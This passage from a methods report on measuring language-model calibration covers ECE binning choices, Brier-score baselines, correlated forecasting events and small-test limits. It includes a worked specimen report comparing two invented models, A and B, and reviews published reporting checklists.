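A forecasting report must specify whether each number is the probability of "yes" or confidence in the likelier answer. The main table should use the probability of "yes", because converting it to confidence in the likelier answer can hide a bias towards "yes" or "no". If the model also answers "yes" or "no", the evaluator should count how often the answer and the number disagree. On KalshiBench, this count would have revealed GPT-5.2's apparent misreading of the prompt.

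The table should also give the number of separate events, because outcomes within an event can be correlated. If each event has $m$ questions whose outcomes have correlation $\rho$, the variance of an observed frequency is about $1 + (m-1)\rho$ times what it would be if the outcomes were independent. With ten questions per event and a correlation of 0.3, the factor is 3.7, so 100 forecasts carry about as much information as 27 independent ones. The correlation is negative for questions such as which team will win a championship, because one "yes" rules out the others. Resampling whole events accounts for both positive and negative correlation. The simulation of chance scores must also preserve these correlations, for example by drawing exactly one winner per championship.

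The share of events that happened provides a baseline. If this share is $\bar z$, a constant forecast of $\bar z$ has a Brier score of $\bar z(1-\bar z)$, and the evaluator can report the improvement over it:

$$1 - \frac{\mathrm{Brier}}{\bar z(1-\bar z)}.$$

On KalshiBench, where 40% of the questions resolved to "yes", Claude Opus 4.5's Brier score was about 6% better than the score from always forecasting 40%. This comparison is more informative than the model's score of 0.227 alone, because the same score would be poor on a test where 5% of events happen. The baseline has a slight advantage, since a real forecaster does not know the share of "yes" outcomes in advance.

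### What changes for small tests

With 100 questions and 20 stated values, each group has five answers on average, too few for its observed frequency to mean much. The signed gap is still useful because, if accuracy is near 80%, its 95% margin of error is about 8 percentage points, small enough to detect the large overconfidence that many models show. A report on a small test should therefore give the signed gap and the Brier score first, include the ECE only beside its chance limit, and omit any ranking by ECE.

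Differences in group size also distort comparisons within a large test. Suppose a model always states 0.80 and is perfectly calibrated on every subject. A subject with 50 questions has an expected gap of about 0.045, and one with 1,000 questions has an expected gap of about 0.010. Sadatsafavi and colleagues point out that a medical model can likewise seem less well calibrated for a minority group just because the test includes fewer patients from that group. The evaluator can correct for the bias or score random subsets of the larger group that match the size of the smaller one.

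### A specimen report for models A and B

A short report on the two invented models could read as follows.

> Both models answered the same 400 questions with the same prompt, and every reply contained a usable number. We chose the main score in advance. It is ECE with absolute gaps, one group per stated value, and at least 100 answers per group.

| Model | Stated probability | Answers | Right | Observed frequency | 95% interval |
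|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 200 | 196 | 0.98 | 0.950–0.992 |
| A | 0.95 | 200 | 174 | 0.87 | 0.816–0.910 |
| B | 0.90 | 200 | 172 | 0.86 | 0.805–0.901 |
| B | 0.95 | 200 | 182 | 0.91 | 0.862–0.942 |

| Score | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.925 | 0.885 |
| Mean stated probability minus accuracy | 0.000 | +0.040 |
| ECE, one group per value (main score) | 0.080 | 0.040 |
| Main score expected from chance (95% limit) | 0.015 (0.030) | 0.015 (0.030) |
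| ECE, 10 equal-width bins, upper edge included | 0.080 | 0.040 |
| ECE, 10 equal-width bins, lower edge included | 0.000 | 0.040 |
| ECE, 20 equal-width bins, upper edge included | 0.080 | 0.040 |
| ECE, equal-mass bins of 100, average over tie orders | 0.080 | 0.041 |
| Brier score | 0.073 | 0.103 |

> On the main score, A's error is higher than B's by 0.04 (95% interval 0.00 to 0.08). With ten bins that include their lower edges, A's error is lower by 0.04 (interval for A minus B: −0.06 to 0.01), because both stated values fall in the same bin and A's errors cancel. We therefore can't tell from these results whether A or B is better calibrated.

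These intervals assume that the two models' mistakes are unrelated, since the invented data give only totals. A real evaluation would resample the questions.

Both models' main scores are above the chance limit. A is underconfident at 0.90 and overconfident at 0.95, so its 0.95 answers should not be treated as safer than its 0.90 answers. B is overconfident by about 4 points on average and clearly overconfident at 0.95, but its result at 0.90 could be chance. The results do not show that either model is better calibrated. A has a lower Brier score, but this largely reflects its higher accuracy, and the interval for the difference in Brier scores includes zero (−0.065 to 0.005).

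If 1,600 answers per model gave the same frequencies, the evaluator could write that B is closer to the truth at the individual values and A is closer on average over both. Calling either model "better calibrated" would still leave out one of these results.

### What published checklists leave out

*Same Answer, Different Confidence* includes a checklist for comparing stated probabilities with token probabilities. It covers the prompt, the grading rule, a ranking measure such as AUROC beside the ECE, and paired intervals, with a winner named only where the intervals exclude zero. It also includes "the ECE estimator and its bins", but omits edge values, ties, minimum sizes and the score expected from chance, although the paper's appendix gives its exact bin edges.

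The short treatment of bins fits that study's results. A different prompt context changed which kind of confidence was better in eight cases, whether the test used 5, 10, 15, 20, 30 or 50 equal-width bins. But the two kinds of confidence had very different errors, and the test did not include equal-mass bins. Comparing two well-calibrated models would be a harder test, because their errors would be closer.

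The same researchers also examined 15 comparisons from 12 published studies. Among other things, they found that 11 of the 15 comparisons specified the text before the answer and 7 linked to their code. They did not record whether the studies gave their binning rules, so we can't tell from the review how often those rules are missing.

The checklist in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* covers missing data better. It lists the share of readable probabilities for each combination of model, dataset and prompt; a minimum share for inclusion (80% in the study); a signed gap; and a repeat with a second wording of the confidence question. It has no item on bins. Both checklists were written for questions with known answers, and neither covers folding or linked events.

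### Keep the ten-bin ECE, replace it or add to it?

The best argument for keeping the conventional score is that it makes results comparable with those of earlier studies. *Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision* uses ten equal-width bins because earlier studies did. The ECE is also easy to explain as an average gap in percentage points, and it is often good enough for large differences. Wang, Khalid and colleagues (2026), in *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency*, reduced Gemini 2.5 Pro's ECE on scientific claims from 23.5% to 12.9% by replacing stated confidence with a combination of two other signals. The choice of bins alone is unlikely to explain so large a change.

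Two scores computed with ten bins are not necessarily comparable, because programs treat edge values and missing numbers differently. Evaluators should therefore report the conventional score as a secondary result and state its edge rule.

The table of stated values shows a user how often answers stated at 90% are right. Others would replace calibration error with the Brier score, which does not show this.

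A simulation by Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Enough*, supports reporting several scores. They gave simulated questions different levels of difficulty and compared simple ways of assigning confidence:

| Confidence | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0.5, the overall accuracy | 0.00 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| The chance of a right answer to that question | 0.01 | 0.17 | 0.83 |
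| 0 or 1, drawn at random with that chance | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.67 |

The ECE is nearly the same for the first two rows, while the other scores clearly differ. The confidence in the second row depends only on the question, so it would be the same for a right and a wrong answer. It still does well on all three scores, so an evaluation that adds more scores can still miss some problems.
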